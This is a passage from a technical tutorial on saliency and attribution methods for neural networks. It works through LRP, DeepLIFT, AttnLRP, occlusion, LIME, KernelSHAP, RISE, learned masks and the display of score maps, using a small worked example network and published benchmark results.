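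With other functions, the methods differ. At an input of 2, tanh has a derivative of 0.07 but a ratio of output to input of 0.48, so LRP still passes on relevance where the gradient has almost vanished. The sigmoid function outputs 0.5 at an input of 0, so its ratio becomes very large near 0. At an input of 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the derivative is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that with the sigmoid function, the epsilon rule concentrates the scores on a few features and produces no meaningful map.

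LRP can use different rules at different layers, so it doesn't always reduce to gradient times input. The gamma rule, for example, gives extra weight to positive contributions, which reduces noise in deep networks. The backward pass assigns a relevance to every hidden neuron, and these values can be used to rank units by their importance for a logit. The pass can also start from a hidden unit, with that unit's activation as the relevance to divide.

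### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, by Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues, propagates differences from a baseline instead of raw values. It runs the network on both the baseline and the input. At each nonlinear function, its Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the change in the function's output between the two runs divided by the change in the function's input.

In the worked network with the baseline (0, 0), the sum before the ReLU of h2 goes from −1 to 3 and the activation goes from 0 to 3, so the ratio is 3/4. The ratio is 1 for h1 and 0 for h3. Backpropagation with these ratios gives 2 × (1, −1) − 3/4 × (1, 1) = (1.25, −2.75), and multiplying by the distances from the baseline gives (3.75, −2.75).

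Within a single layer, DeepLIFT produces the same map as integrated gradients, using one backward pass. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves this, so DeepLIFT amounts to integrated gradients applied layer by layer. Over several layers the two maps can differ, because the chain rule does not hold for average gradients. Ancona and colleagues nevertheless found DeepLIFT a good approximation of integrated gradients in most of their tests, particularly for simple models.

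The layer-by-layer approach costs DeepLIFT its implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that have the same output for every input:

- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), both networks output 1, and integrated gradients gives both the map (1.5, −0.5). DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the network that subtracts 1 late and (2, −1) for the one that subtracts it early. Sundararajan and colleagues report a similar disagreement for LRP, but that disagreement depends on how biases are treated. If the biases keep their share of the output, LRP's epsilon rule gives (3, −1) for both networks.

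DeepLIFT can also lose completeness when a network multiplies activations, as transformers do in every attention layer. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2), which has the value 2 × 1 = 2 on the input (3, 1). If the backward pass uses ordinary derivatives for the product, DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 2, for a total of 4, because each factor receives credit for the whole product. Integrated gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to 2. In tests on recurrent networks, whose gates multiply activations, DeepLIFT failed to produce meaningful maps.

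### Relevance through an attention layer

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It multiplies queries by keys to get attention logits, Z = QKᵀ/√d, where d is the dimension of the key vectors. A softmax turns Z into attention weights A, with each row adding up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values, O = AV. Relevance has to pass back through both matrix products and the softmax.

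AttnLRP, which Han and colleagues used to explain SAE latents, has a rule for each. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive them from Taylor expansions of the operations:

1. At O = AV, divide each output's relevance among the products A_ji·V_ip in proportion to their size, and give half of each share to the attention weight and half to the value.
2. At the softmax, pass relevance from the weights to the logits by R(z_i) = z_i · (R(a_i) − a_i · Σ_k R(a_k)), where a_i is the weight that belongs to the logit z_i.
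3. At Z = QKᵀ/√d, divide the relevance of each logit among its products and again give half to the query and half to the key.

Suppose that one token attends to two others. Both attention logits are 1, so both weights are 0.5. The values are 6 and 2, and the output is 3 + 1 = 4. With this output as the target, relevance flows back as follows:

| Step | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the output | 3 | 1 |
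| Half to the value | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Half to the attention weight | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| From the weight to the logit | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Half of that to the key | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Value and key together | 1.75 | 0.25 |

The first logit has positive relevance because the first token's value, 6, is above the output of 4, so more attention to that token would raise the output. The query's shares, 0.25 and −0.25, cancel out.

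The scores add up to 2 rather than 4 because the softmax rule assigns the other 2 to a hidden bias. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that a softmax over N tokens gives each token a weight of 1/N even when all its inputs are zero, much as a bias makes a layer's output nonzero when its input is zero. AttnLRP is therefore not complete in the sense that integrated gradients is.

The softmax rule applies gradient times input to one operation, and it has a weakness similar to that of a fixed baseline of zero. If both logits were 3 instead of 1, the attention weights and the output would be the same, but the logits' relevances would change to 1.5 and −1.5.

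CP-LRP, an earlier method by Ameen Ali and colleagues, avoids the softmax by treating the attention weights as constants. It assigns all relevance to the values, so the two tokens would get 3 and 1. These scores add up to 4, but the keys and queries get no relevance even though they determined the attention weights.

Layer normalisation rescales each token's activations to a standard spread, and both methods treat the scaling factor as a constant. Otherwise a bias term would absorb almost all the relevance. Relevance passes unchanged through elementwise functions such as GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

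Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens or patches in order from most to least relevant, then in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two curves of the network's output. A larger area indicates a better saliency map.

| Method | ViT-B/16, photographs | LLaMA 2 7B, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 7.85 |
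| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 |

On photographs, AttnLRP used the gamma rule in its linear layers. CP-LRP did almost as well with the same rule, so most of AttnLRP's advantage there comes from the gamma rule rather than from how AttnLRP treats attention. On the language model, where neither method used the gamma rule, AttnLRP clearly outperformed CP-LRP.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result with BERT, a smaller language model. The paper compares each map with the effect of removing one token at a time. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, and skipping the softmax rule helped most in the middle and later layers. On longer reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. But single removals are a questionable standard.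 In tests that removed many tokens in sequence, the ranking from single removals separated important tokens from unimportant ones less well than AttnLRP did, and much less well on the longer reviews.

AttnLRP also assigns relevance to units inside the network. Achtibat and colleagues applied it to the language model Phi-1.5, which completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". One of the neurons with the highest relevance was in layer 17. They collected the sentences that activated it most and computed a map of its activation for each. The maps highlighted words about cold. When they switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another that responded to sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in a candy store. This result supports their descriptions of the two neurons, but strongly amplifying a neuron can steer a model towards a topic even if the neuron matters little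 in normal use.

### Attention without published rules

AttnLRP's published rules assume the standard form of attention, so Nishankar and colleagues could apply the method to only one of their seven vision transformers, ViT-B/16. On that model, AttnLRP's highest score fell inside the rectangle around the object in 83% of photographs. The AttnLRP software has no specific rules for the attention in the other six models and would use generic rules instead. They left out results for those six because the generic rules would not have tested AttnLRP itself.

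Windowed attention, as in Swin, is probably the easier case. Each patch attends only to patches in the same window, but attention within the window still uses a softmax and two matrix products. There is no tested treatment of the steps around these operations, such as shifting the windows between layers and adding a learned term for relative position to the logits. How to handle position is unsolved even in standard transformers. *Revisiting LRP* criticises existing versions of LRP for leaving out positional encodings, which loses the relevance those encodings should receive.

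Linear attention is harder because it has no softmax for the second rule to apply to. A network can therefore compute (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV) and get the same output, and the second order takes much less computation for long inputs. But halving relevance at each product makes the result depend on the order. You et al. illustrate this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6.

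They measured the practical effect of this on two networks with linear attention that shared the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. Both networks classified handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. Their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of 0.79, while their integrated gradients maps were identical. Neither method's maps matched the effects of removing single pixels, with correlations near 0 for AttnLRP and −0.37 for integrated gradients.

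*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to elementary operations such as additions and multiplications rather than to whole attention layers. It follows the graph of operations that software already records for computing gradients, so it needs no separate implementation for each architecture. However, relevance computed this way can still depend on the order in which the network performs its operations.

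## Black-box maps from repeated queries

A black-box method runs the network repeatedly with different parts of the input removed and reads the target each time. Each run is one query. The method doesn't need the network's weights, which even a plain gradient map requires, or a rule for every operation, which AttnLRP requires. Black-box methods differ mainly in which parts they remove together and in how they turn the readings into scores.

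With two inputs there are only four combinations to try. On the input (3, 1), with 0 standing for a removed value, the worked network gives:

| Parts kept | Input to the network | h1 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | (3, 0) | 3 | 4 |
| x2 only | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Both | (3, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Every map of y below comes from the four numbers in the last column.

### Covering one region at a time

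Occlusion removes one part and records how far the target drops:

s_i = f(x) − f(x without part i).

Removing x1 takes y from 1 to 0, so x1 scores 1. Removing x2 takes y from 1 to 4, so x2 scores −3.

On an image, the part is a square window that slides across the picture. Where windows overlap, a pixel's score is the average of the drops for all windows that cover it. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) also divides each drop by the number of pixels in the window. Smaller steps between positions require more queries. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) ran occlusion with a window of 64 by 64 pixels and steps of 8 pixels. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that makes 21 positions in each direction and 441 queries. Steps of one pixel would take 25,921 queries.

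The occlusion map of y, (1, −3), equals the gradient of y at this input, but only by coincidence. As x1 falls from 3 to 1, y falls from 1 to −1, and as x1 falls further to 0, y rises to 0. The net drop in y is therefore 1, the same as the slope at the starting point. On the input (4, 1), the gradient is still (1, −3), but the occlusion map is (2, −3).

Occlusion can show that a unit and the output depend on different parts of an image. Zeiler and Fergus found that, in a photograph of a car, the most active channel of the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, while the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. They also recorded the most probable class for each position of the square. When the square covered the Pomeranian's face but not its ball, the most probable class changed to "tennis ball".

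### Fitting a linear model: LIME

Removing one region at a time gives no information about how regions act together. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes several at once and fits a simple model to the results:

1. Divide the image into superpixels.
2. Draw a random mask z, with z_i = 1 if superpixel i stays and 0 if it turns grey.
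3. Run the network on the altered image x_z and record the target f(x_z).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically a thousand times or more.
5. Fit a linear model g(z) = w_0 + Σ_i w_i·z_i to the recorded values. The weight w_i is the score of superpixel i.

The fit minimises

Σ_z π(z) · (f(x_z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, x_z)²/σ²),

where D is the distance between the original and the altered image, and σ sets how quickly the influence of a sample fades with distance. Altered images that still resemble the original therefore count most. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select K superpixels with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, and then fit the weights of those K by least squares. In their image example, K was 10.

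For text, the parts are words. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The words with the largest weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which its accuracy on held-out messages from the same dataset did not reveal.

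A linear model can't represent interactions. If the network responds only when an eye and a nose are both present, LIME divides the effect between them as though each contributed separately. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well g predicts the recorded values and showing the user that error along with the map. Masks also restrict what LIME can find. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, greying out superpixels can't reveal this, because the remaining superpixels are still sepia.

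Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* that the map also depends on how the image is divided into superpixels. This may be one reason LIME did poorly on stability in the comparison by Nishankar and colleagues. When they changed images slightly, LIME's maps for ResNet-50 changed more than those of any other method, with a score of 1.31 compared with 0.77 for the plain gradient.

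### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the M input parts and the payoff is the change in the target. The parts enter one after another, starting from an empty input, and each gets credit for the change it causes on entering. Averaging over all orders gives the score

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · (f(S with i) − f(S)),

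where S runs over all sets of parts that do not include i, and f(S) is the target when the network receives only the parts in S. In the worked network, the scores are (4, −3) if x1 enters first and (1, 0) if x2 does, as for the two paths from the baseline earlier. Their average is (2.5, −1.5), which adds up to y = 1.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, considered all methods that approximate the target by a sum of one score per present part. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy three requirements:

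- Local accuracy: completeness, with the empty input as the baseline.
- Missingness: a part absent from the original input scores zero.
- Consistency: if the network changes so that a part adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

Occlusion fails the first requirement here, since 1 and −3 add up to −2. The theorem doesn't define "removed", though, and a different definition gives different Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the network's average output over possible values of the missing parts, given the parts in S. This average is hard to compute, so people commonly approximate it by drawing the missing values from a dataset independently of the kept ones, or by inserting a single fixed value, as in the worked network.

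An exact calculation needs 2^M queries, about a million for 20 superpixels and about 10^59 for the 196 patches of ViT-B/16. One way to avoid this is to sample some of the orders. Each sampled order needs up to M − 1 new queries, because the empty and full inputs are the same in every order.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead uses LIME's regression with a different weight for each mask:

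π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|)],

where |z| is the number of parts kept and C(M, |z|) is the number of masks that keep that many. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full mask, which forces the fitted model to be exact on both. With these weights and no Lasso penalty, the regression over all masks returns the Shapley values.

In the example network, the two infinite weights require w_0 = 0 and w_1 + w_2 = 1. The two masks that each keep one part have equal weights, so the fit minimises (4 − w_1)² + (0 − w_2)². The solution is w_1 = 2.5 and w_2 = −1.5, as before.

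If an image is divided into ten parts, a mask that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, and a mask that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. LIME's weights instead decrease steadily as more of the image is removed, so nearly empty images have little influence.

Regression tends to need fewer queries than sampling orders because every query helps to estimate all the scores at once. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the two methods on a decision tree that used 10 features and another that used 3 of 100, and found regression much more accurate for the same number of queries. KernelSHAP has no fixed number of queries, but Lundberg and Lee's shap software defaults to 2,048 plus twice the number of parts, or 2,148 for 50 superpixels. If the software fills in missing parts from several reference images, each query runs the network once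 per reference image.

### Random masks: RISE

LIME and KernelSHAP on images usually need superpixels, since a regression with 50,176 pixels would take far too many queries. RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) avoids the regression. Petsiuk and colleagues multiply the image by N random masks M_n, read the target each time, and average the masks with the target as the weight:

S(λ) = [1 / (N · E[M])] · Σ_n f(x ⊙ M_n) · M_n(λ),

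where λ is a pixel, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the average value of a mask. For masks of zeros and ones, *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the result simply as the mean prediction when a pixel is included.

In the worked network, y is 4 or 1 when x1 is visible, so x1 scores 2.5. When x2 is visible, y is 0 or 1, so x2 scores 0.5, even though adding x2 to x1 lowers y from 4 to 1. The positive score does not mean that x2 supports the target, because RISE averages the target when x2 is visible without comparing that average to the one when x2 is hidden, which is 2. Adding 10 to y would change the RISE map to (12.5, 10.5) but would not change the occlusion map or the Shapley values.

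The same problem makes RISE maps hard to compare between images. Hatakeyama and colleagues show one map whose scores run from 0.016 to 0.023 and another from 0.375 to 0.550, so no fixed score marks an irrelevant pixel. They subtract the mean target when the pixel is hidden, which means replacing M_n(λ)/p in the formula with (M_n(λ) − p)/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a pixel stays visible. For y this gives (2.5, −1.5), and a pixel that never affects the target scores zero. The correction needs no extra queries, so there is little reason to omit it when the sign of a score matters.

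RISE uses coarse masks because masking pixels independently would need many more samples and would create speckled images, to which a network may react erratically. To make each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues filled a 7 by 7 grid with zeros and ones, each equally likely, enlarged it smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels, and cropped a randomly placed area of 224 by 224. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, but some maps were still noisy, especially for pictures with objects of different sizes.

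In a photograph of sheep that ResNet-50 partly classified as "cow", the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep.

### What each score measures

| Method | Map of y | Meaning of a score |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (1, −3) | Drop in the target when only this part disappears |
| Shapley values | (2.5, −1.5) | Average change when this part joins others, over all orders |
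| RISE | (2.5, 0.5) | Average target while this part is visible |
| Corrected RISE | (2.5, −1.5) | Average target while visible minus average while hidden |

The last map agrees with the Shapley values only because there are two parts. With p = 1/2, corrected RISE gives the same weight to every combination of the other parts, whereas Shapley values give the same weight to every order in which the parts can be added. For example, if a target is 1 when all three parts are present and 0 otherwise, each part has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a corrected RISE score of 1/4.

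The choice between occlusion and Shapley values matters most when one part of the input can substitute for another. For example, a unit might output 1 if it detects at least one wheel in a picture with two. Covering either wheel changes nothing, so occlusion gives both wheels 0. If the unit instead needs both wheels, covering either one changes its output to 0, so occlusion gives each wheel 1. The Shapley values are 1/2 for each wheel in both cases. They reveal the redundant wheels that occlusion misses, but they are the same whether the unit needs one wheel or two. Computing both maps shows that the wheels matter and whether the unit needs one or both.

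### The size of the hole and what fills it

A large window can cover both wheels, but it blurs the map because every pixel in the window shares the drop. A small window gives a finer map but misses more redundant evidence. The network may also fill in what a small window hides, which Petsiuk and colleagues note good classifiers do remarkably well from the surroundings. Running two or three window sizes is the obvious check, although each adds another set of queries.

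The network also reacts to whatever fills the hole left by a removed region. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a region painted green, which can look like grass and raise the probability of "giraffe". The outline of the hole can also influence the network's output. According to Petsiuk and colleagues, an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may be classified as a balloon.

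| Filling | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Constant grey or black | Removes all detail | Sharp edges, and a colour that may itself be evidence |
| Blurred copy | No sharp edges | Leaves smooth scenes such as seashores almost intact |
| Random colour with noise | No single colour dominates over many queries | Looks unlike any photograph, and needs more queries |

These are much the same candidates as for the baseline of integrated gradients. But integrated gradients uses faded versions of the whole image, while masking replaces part of an otherwise normal image.

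MC-RISE, a method by Hatakeyama and colleagues, fills the hidden regions with several colours and makes a separate map for each, so the maps show the effect of each colour. A pixel's score in a map is the average target when the pixel has that map's colour minus the average when it is unmasked. For a stop sign, the map for red showed that red around the rim mattered much more than the other colours did, which an ordinary map of the sign's location would not reveal.

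Vision transformers allow another solution, since they can process a variable number of tokens. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TIS that leaves out the tokens of the removed patches, so nothing has to replace them. The network still receives fewer tokens than usual, and someone who can only upload images cannot delete tokens.

Schinagl and colleagues call methods of this kind causally grounded because they measure the effects of real changes to the input. These methods do measure the effect of altering the image, but that effect could come from the missing object or from the patch that replaced it. A map that stays similar with two different patches is better evidence that the effect comes from the missing object.

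### Learned masks

A program can also search for the best mask instead of averaging over many. Dabkowski and Gal distinguish the smallest region that is enough for a confident classification from the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In one photograph of seals, part of a single seal's face was enough for confidence above 90%, but a much larger region had to be removed to prevent the classification.

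If A is the image that fills the gaps, the altered image is x̃ = x ⊙ m + A ⊙ (1 − m), where m is a mask with values between 0 and 1. Dabkowski and Gal look for a mask that minimises

λ1·TV(m) + λ2·AV(m) − log f(x̃) + λ3·f(x̃′)^λ4.

TV(m) penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, and AV(m) is the average mask value, so these two terms favour a smooth, small mask. The third term rewards a high class probability f on the part of the image the mask keeps. The last term penalises a high probability on x̃′, the image with the mask inverted. The numbers λ1 to λ4 set the balance between the terms.

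The meaningful perturbation method of Fong and Vedaldi leaves out the third term and searches only for a region to destroy. Extremal perturbations, a later method by Fong and colleagues, fixes the area of the mask in advance and searches for the mask of that size with the greatest effect.

Such a search looks like a black-box method, but it needs gradients to update the mask. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂m_i = (∂f/∂x̃_i) · (x_i − A_i),

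and the first factor is the network's gradient at the altered image. For y in the worked network, with both mask values at 1 and zero as the filling, the derivatives are 1 × 3 = 3 and −3 × 1 = −3. A search that raises y therefore lowers m_2 until the mask is (1, 0), which keeps x1, removes x2 and gives y = 4.

A search that lowers y reaches its lowest value, −1, at the mask (1/3, 1), which reduces x1 from 3 to 1. None of the four complete masks takes y below 0, so the search has found a dimmed input that the network handles badly rather than a part whose absence matters. In images, such masks can consist of faint patterns that people barely notice but that destroy the prediction. The smoothness penalty, coarse masks and random changes to the filling make them less likely.

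According to Dabkowski and Gal, the search normally takes more than 100 steps per image. Fong and Vedaldi used 300. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass. Dabkowski and Gal therefore trained a second network on 250,000 photographs to predict the mask directly, at more than 100 images per second. At first, this network always masked the most prominent object, whatever class was requested. They corrected this by requesting a wrong class in 30% of the training examples and penalising any mask the network produced for those examples.

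Schinagl and colleagues train a similar network to order the pixels so that removing them in that order lowers the class probability quickly and adding them back raises it quickly. The network gives vision transformers a map with a score for each pixel rather than each patch.

Both networks can make a map without querying the classifier, but training them passes gradients back through it, so they do not help with a closed model. They also only predict the mask a search would find, so on an unusual image the mask could follow the outline of a typical object even if the classifier relied on something else.

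### Searching and estimating gradients with queries alone

*Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman, 2020) describes a search that doesn't use gradients. After each query, the program fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts how much the class probability would drop for every position and size of an occluding window, and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries the window with the greatest expected improvement on the largest drop so far. After 200 queries, the predicted drops form the map.

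This is fewer than half the queries of the 441-position occlusion map. The program also chooses among eight window sizes, from 50 to 150 pixels. It needs fewer queries because it makes most of them where the drop is large. Elsewhere the map is mostly interpolated, so it is poor at finding regions that suppress the target.

It is also possible to estimate the gradient itself. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, add random noise z_k with standard deviation σ to the image n times and compute

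ĝ = [1/(n·σ²)] · Σ_k f(x + z_k) · z_k.

If raising a pixel tends to raise the target, positive noise on that pixel coincides with high values of f, so the pixel's entry in ĝ is positive. The expected value of ĝ is the gradient averaged over the noise, which SmoothGrad computes with backpropagation.

The estimate converges slowly. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between ĝ and the true gradient, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.11 with 10,000 noisy copies and 0.21 with 100,000. Slightly changing each of an image's 150,528 colour values, one at a time, would take 150,529 queries and give almost the exact gradient, provided that the service accepts such small changes and reports their effects on the output.

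Subtracting f(x) from every reading removes some of the noise without changing the expected value. In the worked network with σ = 0.1, this reduces the number of queries needed to estimate the derivative for x1 with a standard error of 0.1 from about 11,100 to about 1,100. Zhang and colleagues instead reduce the noise by disturbing only a random rectangle in each query. With rectangles a tenth the size of the image, the similarity rose to 0.39.

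Zhang and colleagues' estimated gradients still did slightly better than true gradients in tests that delete or insert pixels in order of score. They attribute this to the smoothing effect of the noise. The result is little evidence that the estimates are accurate, since they bear so little resemblance to the true gradients.

### Hidden units and closed models

To make a black-box map of a hidden unit, one records its activation instead of a logit. The four readings for h1 are 0, 3, 0 and 2, which give an occlusion map of (2, −1), Shapley values of (2.5, −0.5) and a RISE map of (2.5, 1).

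Removing parts of an input can also explain why a unit is inactive. On the input (1, 3), h1 is inactive and its gradient is (0, 0). Removing x2 raises its activation to 1, so the occlusion map is (0, −1), which shows that x2 suppresses the unit.

None of this works for a closed model that returns only its outputs, however many queries one makes. If we added a neuron ReLU(x2) to the worked network and gave it a weight of 0 in the logit, every output would stay the same, so no one could tell from the outputs that the neuron exists. An outside user can still make maps for whatever the service returns. If it returns a representation vector, as some image-search services do, the target can be the similarity of two such vectors. Plummer and colleagues adapted occlusion, LIME and RISE to similarity scores.

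Less detailed outputs produce poorer maps. If the network in the worked example has the second logit v = 2h1 − 4 and a service returns only the name of the winning class, all four masks give the first class, so the map is blank even though y varies between 0 and 4.

Models that combine images with language add a further difficulty because they output text. If the probability of each word is available, it can serve as the target. For a captioning model, Petsiuk and colleagues used the probability of a word given the image and the preceding words. They made separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in one caption, and for "white", a word the model had not produced.

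Many closed chat models return only the finished answer, so Zhang and colleagues scored GPT-Vision's answers by comparing them with a reference answer. For simple classification, they measured the distance between the two words in WordNet, a database of word meanings. For longer answers, they used a different, openly available model to turn both texts into vectors and computed the cosine similarity. When they asked about the speed of two cars, GPT-Vision answered wrongly, and the map highlighted the left car but almost none of the right one. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model cannot judge speed from a picture.

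The evidence for that interpretation is weak. The target was the answer's similarity to a reference text, as measured by another model, so a change of wording alone could alter the scores. Chat models may also vary their wording between queries on the same image. Repeating the query on the unaltered image would show how much of the variation is unrelated to the masks.

### What the queries cost

Nishankar and colleagues timed their methods on a single graphics processor, averaging over 1,000 photographs and, for the methods here, eight networks:

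| Method | Type | Time per map |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | White-box | 0.03 s |
| Gradient | White-box | 0.03 s |
| Integrated gradients | White-box | 0.48 s |
| RISE | Black-box | 0.67 s |
| LIME | Black-box | 1.49 s |
| Occlusion | Black-box | 11.01 s |

In the timings by Nishankar and colleagues, occlusion took about 345 times as long as a gradient map. The smaller differences mean little, since SmoothGrad came out faster than a single gradient even though it averages many of them. The black-box times depend on the number of queries, which the paper does not state. Hardware and software also affect the times. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around 10 minutes to make a LIME map of the Inception network.

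Black-box methods take longer, but they do not depend on the network's architecture. On EfficientViT-B2, where attention spreads information across the whole image, Grad-CAM's highest score fell inside the rectangle around the object in 55% of photographs, less than the 61% for a random point. The figures were 90% for LIME, 88% for occlusion and 78% for RISE. On ViT-B/16, however, Grad-CAM reached 93%, while LIME, the best of the three black-box methods, reached 87%.

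When a network is queried over the internet, the delay and price of each query matter more than processor time. If each query takes one second and the queries run one after another, a RISE map with 8,000 masks takes more than two hours, while the 200 queries used by Mokuwe and colleagues take a little over three minutes.

Black-box maps can require fewer passes through the network than gradient maps when someone studies many hidden units in an open model. A single forward pass yields the activations of all units, so the 441 queries of an occlusion map provide maps for every unit in the network. Gradient maps for the 2,048 channels in the last layer of ResNet-50 need 2,048 backward passes per image. LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE can also reuse their queries across units, but learned masks and Bayesian searches cannot, because they choose each new query based on how one target responded to the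 previous ones.

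## Turning scores into a picture

White-box and black-box methods both produce an array of scores, which software then turns into a picture. The software may combine colour channels, drop the scores' signs, clip extreme scores, rescale the rest, enlarge a coarse grid, assign colours and lay the result over the photograph. Each step can change which parts of the input seem to matter, even though the original scores stay the same.

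### Combining the colour channels

The gradient maps described earlier gave each pixel the largest absolute value of its three colour scores, but that is only one option. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, compare several ways to combine the three scores, using networks that detect diseased or damaged barley grains. For a pixel with the scores 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, the common rules give very different results:

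| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Sum | −0.2 |
| Mean | −0.07 |
| Maximum | 0.2 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.5 |
| Root mean square | 0.32 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.8 |

Only the sum and the mean show that the three scores are negative on balance. The maximum is positive if any colour has a positive score, and the last three rules never give a negative result. The order of the steps also changes the result. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) uses a recipe from SmoothGrad that takes absolute values and then adds up the channels, which gives 0.8 here. Adding first and then taking the absolute value would give 0.2.

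For contributions, the plain sum is the best choice because it preserves completeness.

### Keeping or dropping the sign

For the logit y on the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients gave the scores (3.75, −2.75). Software can prepare them for display in several ways:

| Processing | Displayed values |
|---|---|
| Take absolute values, then scale the smallest to 0 and the largest to 1 | (1, 0) |
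| Take absolute values, then divide by the largest | (1, 0.73) |
| Set negative scores to 0, then divide by the largest | (1, 0) |
| Keep the signs and divide by the largest absolute value | (1, −0.73) |
| Scale positive and negative scores separately | (1, −1) |

The procedure in the first row is common, and Nishankar and colleagues apply it to all their maps. Here it makes x2 look irrelevant, although x2 lowers the logit by almost three quarters as much as x1 raises it. The procedure in the fourth row avoids this if the colour scale has white at zero, because x1 then gets the full positive colour and x2 gets a slightly paler version of the negative colour.

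The strong negative score of x2 disappears in the first row only because there are two inputs. If a third input had a score of 0, the displayed values would be (1, 0.73, 0), and x2 would look like strong support for the target. A photograph nearly always has some pixels with scores close to zero, so a strong negative score is more likely to look like support than to disappear.

*A matter of attitude* (2023) explains how absolute values became standard. It reports that signed gradients gave clearer maps on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but worse ones on the photographs of ImageNet, which became the usual test for image networks. This is plausibly because MNIST digits are always light on a dark background, whereas an object in a photograph may be lighter or darker than its surroundings, so the sign of a gradient depends partly on the lighting. The paper proposes drawing two maps,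 one for pixels that raise the class score when their values increase and one for pixels that lower it.

Dropping the sign makes sense when a map only needs to show where the relevant pixels are. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests whether maps find a hidden trigger that controls a network's output, and the three gradient-based methods did better with absolute values on all three datasets. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) also uses absolute values, because its reference masks show where a signal is, not whether it raises or lowers the output. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) instead keeps only positive scores, to compare signed maps with those of CAM methods, which have no negative scores.

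Dropping the sign loses too much information to explain what a unit responds to. A network that computes −y instead of y has the scores (−3.75, 2.75), so its absolute map is the same even though each input has the opposite effect. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, warn that maps of very different networks can look alike for this reason.

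They also describe two kinds of negative scores in photographs. Some lie next to positive scores along the same edge and mostly add clutter. Others cover a whole object that counts against the class. Since it is hard to know in advance which kind an image has, they recommend looking at both signs first and hiding the negative scores only if those are redundant.

### Clipping extreme scores

A few pixels often have far higher scores than the rest. Sundararajan and colleagues computed integrated gradients for a photograph of a fireboat and displayed the positive scores, making each pixel's brightness proportional to its score and giving the highest score the maximum brightness, 255. The picture showed some of the boat's water jets but not others, and the boat was missing. It looked much like a picture of only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held 7.7% of the total.

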